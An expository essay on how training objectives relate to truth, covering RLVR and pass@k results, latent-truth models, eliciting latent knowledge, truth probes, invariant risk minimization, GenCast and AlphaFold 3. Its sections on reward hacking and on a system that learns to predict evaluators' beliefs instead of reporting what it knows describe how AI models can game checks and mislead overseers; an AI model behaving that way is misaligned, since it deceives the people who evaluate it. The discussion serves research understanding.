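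The ranking of two models by pass@k can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a pretrained model has a 1 in 20 chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, while a trained model always solves one and never solves the other. Pass@1 is 50% for the trained model and 5% for the pretrained model. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves only one, but the pretrained model will almost certainly solve both.

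Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The pretrained model also gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, though the researchers tested this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and does not add new ones.

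Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for right answers with wrong reasoning. On the AIME, for example, random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a right answer only if a language model also judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its pretrained version at every k up to 1,024.

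This result relies on a model's judgements, only some of which the researchers checked by hand. Yue and colleagues had manually checked the pretrained model's reasoning on the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and found that it reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 it had answered. They also found the same reversal in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain only part of the pattern.

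Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more probable on average, if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning. The theorem does not help on tasks where the answer barely depends on the written reasoning.

Another reply is that most training runs are too short. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model called ProRL for much longer and argued that it learned to solve problems beyond the reach of its starting model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which several of the same researchers co-wrote, compared the two models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

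On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, the first version of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training can add solutions, though here it lost more than it added. Some of the gains and losses may be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average will fail to solve it in 37% of runs of that length.

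Which score matters depends on whether the user has a verifier. A programmer with good tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes, so she benefits from a high pass@256. A student who asks for one answer and can't check it needs a high pass@1.

### Why some solutions disappear

Yang tested how far chance or test design could explain these reversals. At the usual limits on answer length, only one of nine published RLVR models showed a reversal that met his statistical standard, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models. The length limit mattered because models often write longer answers before RLVR, and cut-off answers count as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

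Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model. One was ahead by 7.6 percentage points on the first attempt and behind by 2.0 after 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss. The reversal therefore occurs in some cases, but it is smaller and less general than it appeared in the early graphs.

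The average hides large differences between problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang's general formula suggests how this can happen. In it, training can sharpen the pretrained probabilities, by raising them to a power greater than 1, as well as reward right answers. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 10% of the time. On the first, the other 90% goes to a single wrong answer, and on the second, it is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers. If we square all the probabilities and apply the reward with λ at 0.5, the chance of a right answer rises to 89% on the second question. On the first it falls to 8.4%, so a common wrong answer can become more likely even though the verifier rejects it.

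The lost problems in Yang's data fit this account. After training, the success rate fell to zero on about 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model had solved, and the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer on these problems. Most of them remained unsolved even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens from the start of a correct solution.

In a controlled comparison, four models trained with GRPO fell behind their starting model after about 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind up to 4,096. A model trained on worked solutions by supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum likelihood on chosen examples, stayed ahead throughout. Wu and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on six benchmarks, while an RLVR method reduced it on four. One would expect these results for supervised fine-tuning because maximum likelihood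 heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything in its data.

### When every attempt fails

A check can only select from the answers it receives. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every answer in a GRPO group fails, all the rewards equal the group average, so every advantage is zero. The reward for that question then contributes nothing to training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a right answer only about 0.16% of the time.

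The main obstacle here is that the model hardly ever produces the answer that training should reward, so training can't reach the optimum. The KL penalty is a lesser obstacle, since with λ at 0.1 the optimum would still raise a one-in-10,000 chance of that answer to about 69%.

Partial credit can help when a model never earns the full reward. For *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a family of programming puzzles in an unfamiliar language, so that their model was unlikely to have seen anything similar. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and it made no progress when training rewarded only complete solutions. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, and after this warm-up rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model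 solved all the test puzzles.

This is the clearest evidence that RLVR can produce solutions that a model practically never found before. But on a harder family of puzzles, the same method's rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. In a separate experiment, a model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. It succeeded on 60% to 70% of new combinations of skills it had practised separately, but almost never on problems that required a qualitatively different solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that proof checkers and simulators could provide partial credit in mathematics and science too.

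Cai and colleagues instead supplied the missing solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what their model could solve, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned their model on these before continuing with GRPO. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. They also failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

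So training can get past the limits of the pretrained model, but it needs some way to do so. Cai and colleagues' method uses more maximum likelihood training on a few well-chosen texts.

### Answers that exploit the checker

An answer can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the check, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a trick that passes the check without solving it. If both earn a reward of 1, the optimum preserves their ratio, and about one accepted answer in 2,000 is a trick. But if the chance of a real solution is one in a million, tricks outnumber real solutions by 100 to 1. Exploits are therefore especially dangerous on the hardest problems, where people most want help and may find it hardest to notice the trick.

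A grader that gives scores makes matters worse if a trick can score higher than an honest answer. If the honest answer scores 1 and the trick scores 2, then with λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the trick over the honest answer by about 22,000. The trick becomes 11 times as probable as the honest answer, even on the easier problem. Raising λ to 1 reduces the factor to 2.7, so the trick stays rare, but it would also limit the share of right answers to 59% in the example of the primes.

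DeepSeek graded reasoning tasks with fixed rules rather than neural networks because it had observed that models learn to exploit neural graders during large-scale training. Its later model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to handle writing and general conversation, so the company used learned graders for those tasks. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

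The program that classifies 49 as prime shows that fixed rules can have flaws too. Engineers can add 49 to the tests once they notice the error. When a model exploits a learned grader, they may not be able to say which rule it broke.

### Questions without a checker

*SARL* (2026) calls the reliance on known answers and automatic verifiers a bottleneck, because many questions have no agreed answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that most work on reinforcement learning for reasoning trains and tests models in domains that have a verifier. For open-ended requests, developers usually train models on preferences. A historian's account of why a war began may persuade every grader and still be wrong, and no automatic test can check it.

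Even when a question has a definite answer, checking a model's answers during training is different from checking them when someone uses the model. Reynolds distinguishes between constraints that come from a model's past corrections and live constraints that can catch a new error. A model trained against tests may write better programs, but a compiler or a new test is still needed to reveal a mistake in a new program.

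The same applies to the sentence about 3.2 mg of lead. If developers rewarded a model for matching thousands of past laboratory results, it would learn which amounts are typical for each kind of sample, but someone would still have to measure a new sample to find out how much lead it contains.

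## Two other routes: truth as a hidden cause, and invariance

For many questions there is no verifier, only a collection of reports that may be wrong. There are two proposals for finding the truth in these cases. The first is to still use likelihood, but with a model in which the truth is a hidden cause of what people say. The second is to look for relations that stay the same when the source of the data changes.

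### Three reporters and no answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often doctors make mistakes when several of them assess the same patients and nobody knows the right assessments. Their model treats the right assessment of each patient as a hidden (latent) variable that causes the doctors' assessments. In a simple version, each doctor has a fixed accuracy and errs independently of the others. Maximum likelihood then estimates the accuracies from the doctors' assessments alone.

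Suppose three reporters answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. Each reporter is right 80% of the time. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

An analyst who sees only the reports can work backwards from this figure. Write each reporter's accuracy as (1 + x)/2, so that x is 0.6 for an accuracy of 80% and zero for someone who answers by tossing a coin. Two reporters then agree with probability (1 + x₁x₂)/2. If every pair agrees 68% of the time,

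x₁x₂ = x₁x₃ = x₂x₃ = 0.36

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.36, so x₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6. The other two must have the same value, because all the products are positive. Either all three reporters are right 80% of the time, or all three are right 20% of the time. (Two reporters would not be enough, since an agreement rate of 68% also fits one reporter who is always right and another who is right 68% of the time.)

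The method can do better than counting votes. If the accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, the first reporter agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree 52% of the time. The same calculation recovers the three accuracies, again up to a reversal. If the first reporter says "yes" and the other two say "no", the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "yes".

But likelihood cannot distinguish an accuracy of 80% from an accuracy of 20%, because both hypotheses give every possible pattern of reports the same probability. Every answer that is true under the first hypothesis is false under the second. When all three reporters say "yes", the probability that "yes" is true is 98.5% under the first and 1.5% under the second. Asking more questions would not make the two hypotheses identifiable.

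Choosing between the two hypotheses requires an assumption from outside the reports, for example that people are right more often than wrong. A single question with a known answer also helps a great deal, because the second hypothesis reverses all the answers at once. If the answer is known to be "yes" and all three reporters say "yes", the likelihood ratio is 0.512 to 0.008, or 64 to 1, in favour of 80% accuracy.

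### What copied errors do

Now suppose that the third reporter secretly copies the second. All three are still right 80% of the time, and the first still agrees with each of the others 68% of the time, but the second and third always agree. The analyst's equations become

x₁x₂ = x₁x₃ = 0.36 and x₂x₃ = 1

Leaving aside the reversed solution, x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₁ is 0.36. The analyst concludes that the copyist and his source never make mistakes, and that the independent reporter is right only 68% of the time. The independent reporter disagrees with the other two on 32% of the questions. On these, the analyst is certain that the other two are right, although they are wrong half the time. Her model fits the reports perfectly, so she can't detect the error from them.

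A fourth, independent reporter would expose the copying, because no set of four accuracies fits all six rates of agreement. But extra reporters do not help if everyone relies on the same flawed source. Suppose each reporter independently repeats an encyclopedia's answer 80% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise, and the encyclopedia is right 70% of the time. Any two reporters still agree 68% of the time, so the analyst estimates their accuracy at 80%. Their real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. When all three agree, the analyst is 98.5% sure of their answer, but it is right only 69% of the time.

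The hidden variable she has recovered is what the encyclopedia says. Likelihood can show that the reports have a common cause, but calling that cause the truth requires a further assumption.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

When developers train an AI system on human judgements, those judgements can play the same role as the encyclopedia. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose developers want to train a system to answer questions honestly about things it has learned but they cannot observe. They can give feedback only on answers they can evaluate. The system can do well on those answers either by reporting what it has learned or by predicting what a human would believe. If the human is right about all the training questions, both strategies give the same answers.

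Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer programs are correct. The labels are all accurate because the engineer understands the training programs. Later the system examines a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest reporter calls this program incorrect, while an "evaluation simulator" calls it correct because the engineer would.

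Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the system itself assigns it the highest probability. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Rewarding true answers may still fail to produce honesty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training may produce the simulator. Each training label has the same probability under the reporter as under the simulator, so their likelihoods are equal however many labels there are.

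The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern a system can learn. Then only the simulator performs optimally. Suppose the engineer mislabels 100 of 10,000 programs because she always misses one kind of fault. A simulator that has learned this pattern predicts every label correctly. An honest reporter that allows for a 1% rate of labelling errors, but doesn't predict where they occur, has an average log-loss of 0.056 nats per label. The likelihood therefore favours the simulator by 560 nats over the 10,000 labels.

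The theorem shows that training with perfect labels may produce a simulator, not that it probably will. It also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. A developer could favour honest reporting on other grounds, for instance if it were the simpler strategy. It is hard to say in advance which strategy is simpler, because a simulator needs a model of the engineer, while an honest reporter needs a way to translate whatever the network represents into the engineer's terms. Friedl and colleagues set the translation problem aside by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

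### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities, instead of imitating or pleasing people. Their main concern is safety, since they want a system without goals of its own that could check the actions of AI agents. But they also try to make the truth, rather than what people say, the target of training.

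*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for text. The first step is to rewrite the sources. If author A states X, the system records "A wrote X", with details such as the source and date, instead of recording X as a fact. This record is true even if X is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts in their own right.

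The second step introduces "X is true" as a hidden variable that may help explain why A wrote X. A neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate the posterior probabilities of such statements given all the data. Another component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that may be relevant to a question.

This resembles the model of the three reporters on a much larger scale. It also partly answers the complaint that language models learn only what people write, because a user could ask for the probability that X is true separately from the probability that someone would say X. If 70% of writers give a false answer, the Predictor could in principle forecast that percentage correctly and still assign the answer a low probability of being true.

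Measurements and proofs can serve the same purpose as the question with a known answer. They show how often various kinds of source are right, which counts against the hypothesis that reverses everything. But much of what people write about, such as the motives of historical figures, has never been measured. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will tend to dominate the posterior in such areas too, because a single fact can explain many reports in different contexts. They present this as an unproven premise that researchers must test.

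The premise is reasonable when the alternative is a series of coincidences. If ten newspapers each independently have a 1% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that all ten make it is 1 in 10²⁰. But if all ten copied one faulty agency report, that explains their agreement as simply as the truth does. To tell these explanations apart, the system needs evidence about who copied whom, which records of sources and dates may sometimes provide.

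Training would also penalise inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the Predictor gives rain a probability of 30%, and gives a late train a probability of 80% if it rains and 10% if it stays dry. When asked directly, it should then give a late train a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. This rule is the law of total probability, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that if a predictor violates it, its answers depend on how one breaks the question down. Such checks can reveal errors, but passing them doesn't guarantee truth, since the hypothesis that all three reporters are right 20% of the time is also consistent.

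Much of the proposal has not been built yet. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the step that rewrites the sources but do not supply a finished algorithm. Their arguments about accuracy concern how closely the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior as computing power grows. They accept that the posterior itself can be wrong if the model is misspecified, the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

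They also claim only to have partly mitigated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The system has to express its hidden variables in ordinary language, which people can inspect, but the network could still contain representations that are never expressed this way. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Their theorems concern feedback from an evaluator, whereas the Predictor would learn from a fixed dataset. But the same difficulty arises wherever the data don't distinguish "X is true" from "a well-informed person would say X".

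### Truth probes

If a network represents the truth internally, researchers might be able to read it from there and ignore what the network says. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that requires no answer key. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If the probe gives the statement a probability of p and its negation a probability of p′, training minimises the average of

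(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, as do 0.1 and 0.9. As with the three reporters, the formula cannot distinguish the truth from its exact reversal. A probe that detects what most people believe could also achieve a low loss, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

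Tests of probes have had mixed results. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2023 that probes could do well on ordinary statements but fail on negated ones, which suggests that the probes had picked up something other than truth. In 2024 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could usually recover the right answer in those cases, which is encouraging evidence that a network can represent an answer it does not give. But the researchers could check the probes against known answers, which nobody can do in the case that Christiano and colleagues worry about.

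### Truth as what stays the same

Lopez-Paz regards likelihood as the wrong standard for truth and proposes judging a statement by whether it remains the same under relevant changes of environment. The idea comes partly from Nozick's later book *Invariances* (2001), which defines objective facts as those invariant under all admissible transformations.

Physics provides clear examples of invariance. A rod that measures one metre to an observer moving with it measures 80 centimetres to an observer it flies past at 60% of the speed of light. But the space-time interval between two events, which combines distance and time, is the same for both observers. Lopez-Paz also cites Augustin-Jean Fresnel's equations for the intensity of reflected light. Fresnel believed that light travels through an ether, an idea physicists later abandoned, but his equations survived intact in James Clerk Maxwell's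 theory of electromagnetism. The equations describe relations between quantities, and Lopez-Paz expects to find the truth in such relations and mechanisms.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou, Lopez-Paz et al., 2019) turned the idea into a method for machine learning. Its example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the program learns to use the background and fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are in pastures, and 90% in another's, the difference is a clue that the background is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Engineers commonly pool and shuffle all the photographs, which removes this clue.

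Invariant Risk Minimization, or IRM, therefore keeps the environments separate. It looks for a representation φ, which extracts features from the input, and a predictor w that uses those features:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other predictor based on φ has a lower loss than w

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The constraint allows only features for which the same rule is best in every environment. If the loss is log-loss and w can be any function, this means that once the features are known, the environment a case came from gives no further information about the answer. The sum above the constraint is still needed, because a predictor that ignores its input can also be invariant.

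### A heater and a thermometer

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with three variables. One can think of X₁ as the setting of a heater, Y as the temperature of the room and X₂ as the reading of a thermometer, each measured as a difference from its average:

X₁ = random noise with variance e²

Y = X₁ + random noise with variance e²

X₂ = Y + random noise with variance 1

The noise is normally distributed, and e² differs between environments. The task is to predict the temperature from a weighted sum of the heater setting and the thermometer reading. In each environment, the best weights are 1/(e² + 1) for the setting and e²/(e² + 1) for the reading. These weights change with e², so using both inputs violates the constraint. If the predictor uses only the setting, the best weight is always 1. IRM therefore keeps the setting and discards the reading.

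This makes the estimate much less accurate. At e² = 9, the expected squared error is 0.9 with the best weights, 0.1 and 0.9, but 9 with the heater alone. For normally distributed noise, minimising squared error is a form of maximum likelihood, so likelihood strongly favours using the thermometer.

If someone takes the weights 0.1 and 0.9 to a new environment without adjusting them, the error is 0.01e² + 0.81 as long as the thermometer works as before. The results for several situations are as follows:

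| Situation | Error with both inputs | Error with heater only |
|---|---|---|
| e² = 9 | 0.90 | 9 |
| e² = 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| e² = 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| e² = 9, thermometer stuck at its average | 16.3 | 9 |
| e² = 9, thermometer stuck at a million | about 810 billion | 9 |

The rule that uses both inputs still wins at e² = 1 and in every noisier room. It loses when e² falls below about 0.82, because the thermometer's own error then matters more than the uncertainty it removes. It also loses if something interferes with the thermometer. Arjovsky and colleagues defend the heater rule by its worst-case error. They allow environments in which X₂ takes an arbitrary value, such as a million, and only the heater rule's error stays bounded across all the environments they allow.

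The heater rule is also correct about causes. Turning up the heater warms the room, but warming the thermometer with one's hand does not. Still, it would be odd for someone who wants to know the current temperature to ignore a working thermometer. If somebody opens a window, the reading falls but the heater's setting stays the same, so a belief based on the thermometer comes closer to meeting Nozick's variation condition. Invariance picks out the mechanism that holds everywhere, which in this example means discarding the best evidence of the current temperature.

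The conflict disappears if the class is realizable in a strong sense, meaning that some rule in it has zero error in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that such a rule is invariant, and that ordinary training can find it without any constraint, given data from enough environments. If the class is too limited, invariance can be useless. Suppose Y is always the square of X, and X follows a bell curve centred on zero whose width varies between environments. Among straight lines through the origin, the only invariant rule is the one that always predicts zero, even though X completely determines Y.

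### A weak experimental record

The best-known test of IRM uses Colored MNIST, a modified collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave one label to the digits 0 to 4 and another to the digits 5 to 9, then switched a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, the colour matched the label in 10% of cases.

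A network that only minimised its training loss relied on colour. It was right on 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images. A network trained with IRM was right on 70.8% of the training images and 66.9% of the test images. A network that saw only grey images was right on 73.0% of the test images.

The IRM constraint is hard to impose directly, so the experiment used an approximation called IRMv1. It adds a penalty that depends on how steeply the loss in each environment changes when one rescales the predictions. If a predictor is the best possible in an environment, rescaling can't improve it, so the penalty for that environment is zero.

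Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor that is invariant across its training environments will remain so in new ones, but the proof covers only linear relationships and may require many training environments. For 100 input variables and a representation that keeps 50 independent combinations of them, it requires more than 52 environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear problems, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

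Later results were less favourable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another coloured version of the digits and split the training data into environments in two ways. IRM never did better than ordinary training, while a network that saw only grey images worked perfectly. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRM's accuracy averaged 62.8% on Colored MNIST and 55.3% on a similar set of clothing images. The standard deviations were 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points, so some runs probably did no better than guessing.

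*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor can fail even when its penalty is close to zero. It constructs one that agrees with the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and with ordinary loss minimisation on everything else. In the photograph example, the program would classify animals by their shape in familiar surroundings but by the background in surroundings unlike any in the training set, which is where engineers wanted the method to help.

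Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence that IRM improves on ordinary training "was limited". He gives two reasons. A label such as "cow" contains very little information about how a program should reach it, and the optimisation problem is so hard that researchers have to use approximations.

### Questioning a language model from several angles

Lopez-Paz suggests that language models may succeed where IRM struggled, because they can write out their reasoning as well as an answer. The label "waterbird" doesn't show whether a classifier relied on the bird or on the water behind it, but a written explanation might. This works only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, but on some tasks the answer barely depends on the written reasoning.

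In his procedure, the environments are contexts in which someone might ask the question:

- The model receives a question and lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that could change the answer.
- It answers the question once from each perspective.
- It then reads all the answers and extracts what they have in common.
- As an optional last step, engineers train the model on the result.

For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Unlike a majority vote over repeated answers to the same question, this procedure changes the context each time and does not choose an answer because it is frequent. Lopez-Paz only sketches the procedure and reports no experiments with it.

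The procedure should help to filter out guesses that vary from one context to the next, such as a guess at a birthday the model does not know, but its results depend heavily on the choice of contexts. A cook at sea level will say that water boils at 100 °C, and a mountaineer at 3,000 metres will say about 90 °C. Both are right, and the invariant answer is a relation between boiling point and air pressure. Lopez-Paz would accept this, since his principle is to frame a question so that its answer matches across situations. But if the model adds a homeopath to its panel of doctors, hardly any medical claim will be invariant. It would be sensible to exclude the homeopath because homeopathy is false, but that is the kind of thing the procedure was meant to find out.

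Following Nozick, Lopez-Paz replies that scientists work out the facts and the admissible transformations together, using each to correct the other. This fairly describes how physicists came to replace length with the space-time interval. But they had precise measurements to correct them, and a model that invents its own perspectives and judges its own answers has no such check. Lopez-Paz also warns that with too many contexts the common core may become empty, and that different periods should not count as environments when a model learns from new data, because it would then reject every new pattern.

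Errors that run through all the training data are even harder to deal with. If every obituary copied the same wrong birthday, the model will probably give that date from every perspective, and the error will appear invariant. The perspectives then share a source, like the reporters who all relied on one encyclopedia. One remedy Lopez-Paz suggests is consulting other models, but this helps less than it may seem if those models learned from much the same text.

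Reynolds also makes a testable prediction. He expects that comparing a model's answers with one another will help most when the problem is incoherence, and that looking things up will help most when the model lacks access to a record. For the birthday, that record would be the birth certificate, as long as nobody copied its date from the obituary.

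## Which criterion suits which task

A believable birthday that a language model makes up may suit a character in a novel but be an error in a biography, which needs the person's actual birthday. Whether a plausible answer is good enough depends on what counts as success, whether anyone will later observe the truth, and what constraints the answer has to meet.

### When resemblance is the goal

Suppose someone asks a program for a picture of a cat to illustrate a children's book. The picture succeeds if it looks like a cat. The cat does not have to exist, so nobody will ever find out that the picture was wrong. The constraints are also loose, since an illustrator may want a cat with blue fur. Likelihood is a suitable training objective here because the user wants a picture that resembles those from some source. It is less suitable for choosing among finished pictures because, as Theis explains,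 very probable outputs can look unrealistic. Human viewers' judgement is a better criterion for that choice.

Fiction is similar, except that a story has to be internally consistent. If a detective loses an arm in the first chapter, he can't use both hands in the fifth. Bottou and Schölkopf's narrative necessity covers constraints of this kind, and a model can learn them from text.

Now suppose the picture is for a poster about a missing cat. The owner describes a grey cat with one white paw, and the program adds a plausible white chest that the real cat doesn't have. The picture is as realistic as before, but the neighbours will look for the wrong cat. A thousand such pictures might still show the right proportion of grey cats with white chests, just as diagnoses made at random can give the right number of cases but assign them to the wrong patients.

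### Weather forecasts

A weather model's source is much closer to the world than a language model's source, which is people who write about the world. If a weather model matches its source, its probabilities are right for the weather, and within days anyone can compare a forecast with what happened.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, describe GenCast, a generative model from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather around the globe for 15 days in steps of 12 hours. It represents the weather at one moment by about 87 million numbers, which give the temperature, wind and other variables on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. If X₀ is the present weather and X₋₁ the weather 12 hours earlier, the probability of a whole forecast is

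p(X₁…X₃₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × p(X₃₀ | X₂₉, X₂₈)

Language models use the same chain rule, but they condition each token on much more than the last two steps.

Many earlier machine-learning models produced a single forecast that minimised squared error. The best forecast by that standard is the average of the possible futures, which may not itself be a possible future. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average is no wind, although both futures are stormy. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast*, an earlier version of the study, that a leading model of this type, GraphCast, strongly underestimated wind speeds. Its maps also became blurred.

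GenCast draws samples instead. For each forecast step, it starts from random noise, which a neural network removes in 20 stages, guided by the two previous weather states. To train the network, the researchers added noise to real changes in the weather and minimised a weighted squared error between the network's output and the noise-free original. Squared error does not blur the result here because, when little noise remains, few weather states fit the network's input, and their average is sharp. Although this loss differs from log-loss, both are used to match the distribution of the data.

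Different starting noise leads to a different forecast, and 50 such forecasts form an ensemble. If 15 of them contain a storm, the ensemble gives the storm a probability of 30%.

The researchers trained GenCast on data from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. They compared it with ENS, the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome,

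CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Lower CRPS scores are better. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 10° or 20°, with equal probability. A forecaster who gives each a 50% chance scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 whichever occurs. One who predicts 15° with certainty scores 5, and one who predicts either 10° or 20° with certainty also scores 5 on average. Like log-loss, CRPS is a proper score.

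GenCast scored significantly better than ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Temperatures at neighbouring altitudes tend to rise and fall together, so these are not independent tests. GenCast's forecasts of tropical cyclone paths one to four days ahead were about as accurate as ENS forecasts made 12 hours later. The spread within GenCast's ensembles was close to the size of its errors. A version that forecasts only the average, and varies its forecasts by slightly changing the starting weather, was consistently overconfident and did worse than GenCast on 99% of the comparisons.

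Such forecasts are useful even for improbable events. Suppose that preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the damage it would do to an unprepared population. Officials should prepare whenever the probability of a heatwave exceeds 5%, so it is enough for three forecasts out of 50 to show one. In the earlier version of the study, GenCast was 1.9 times as valuable as ENS for this decision one day ahead, by a standard measure of a forecast's usefulness.

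The "truth" in these tests is a reconstruction. The researchers trained GenCast on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical simulation, and scored it against the same record. They scored ENS against a different reconstruction, the one that goes with the Centre's own forecasts. They left rainfall out of the main results because they did not trust the ERA5 rainfall data. The test year came straight after the training period, so it is weak evidence of how GenCast would do in a much warmer climate.

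Later work suggests that the result does not depend on one system. In *ArchesWeatherGen*, Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that their generative model also beats ENS on all the headline variables of a common benchmark. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses GenCast as the baseline for a newer model.

### Protein structures

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts how the atoms of proteins and other biological molecules are arranged in space. A prediction succeeds if it is close to the structure found by experiment. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested the system on structures that became public after its training data ended. On a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules bound to them, AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecules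 far more accurately than traditional programs, although those programs had information from the solved structure.

Like GenCast, AlphaFold 3 turns random noise into a definite result, step by step. The local structure is sharp even where the network is uncertain about the positions. This sharpness is an advantage for weather, since the atmosphere is always in some definite state. But some stretches of protein have no stable shape, so a sharp structure misrepresents them. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent plausible-looking structure in these regions, which they call hallucination.

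To reduce the problem, AlphaFold 3's developers added structures predicted by an earlier system, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. That system typically represents disordered regions as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar loops and invented far less structure as a result. The loops are also inaccurate, but biologists can recognise them as a sign of disorder. The remedy works because AlphaFold-Multimer put the loops in roughly the right places.

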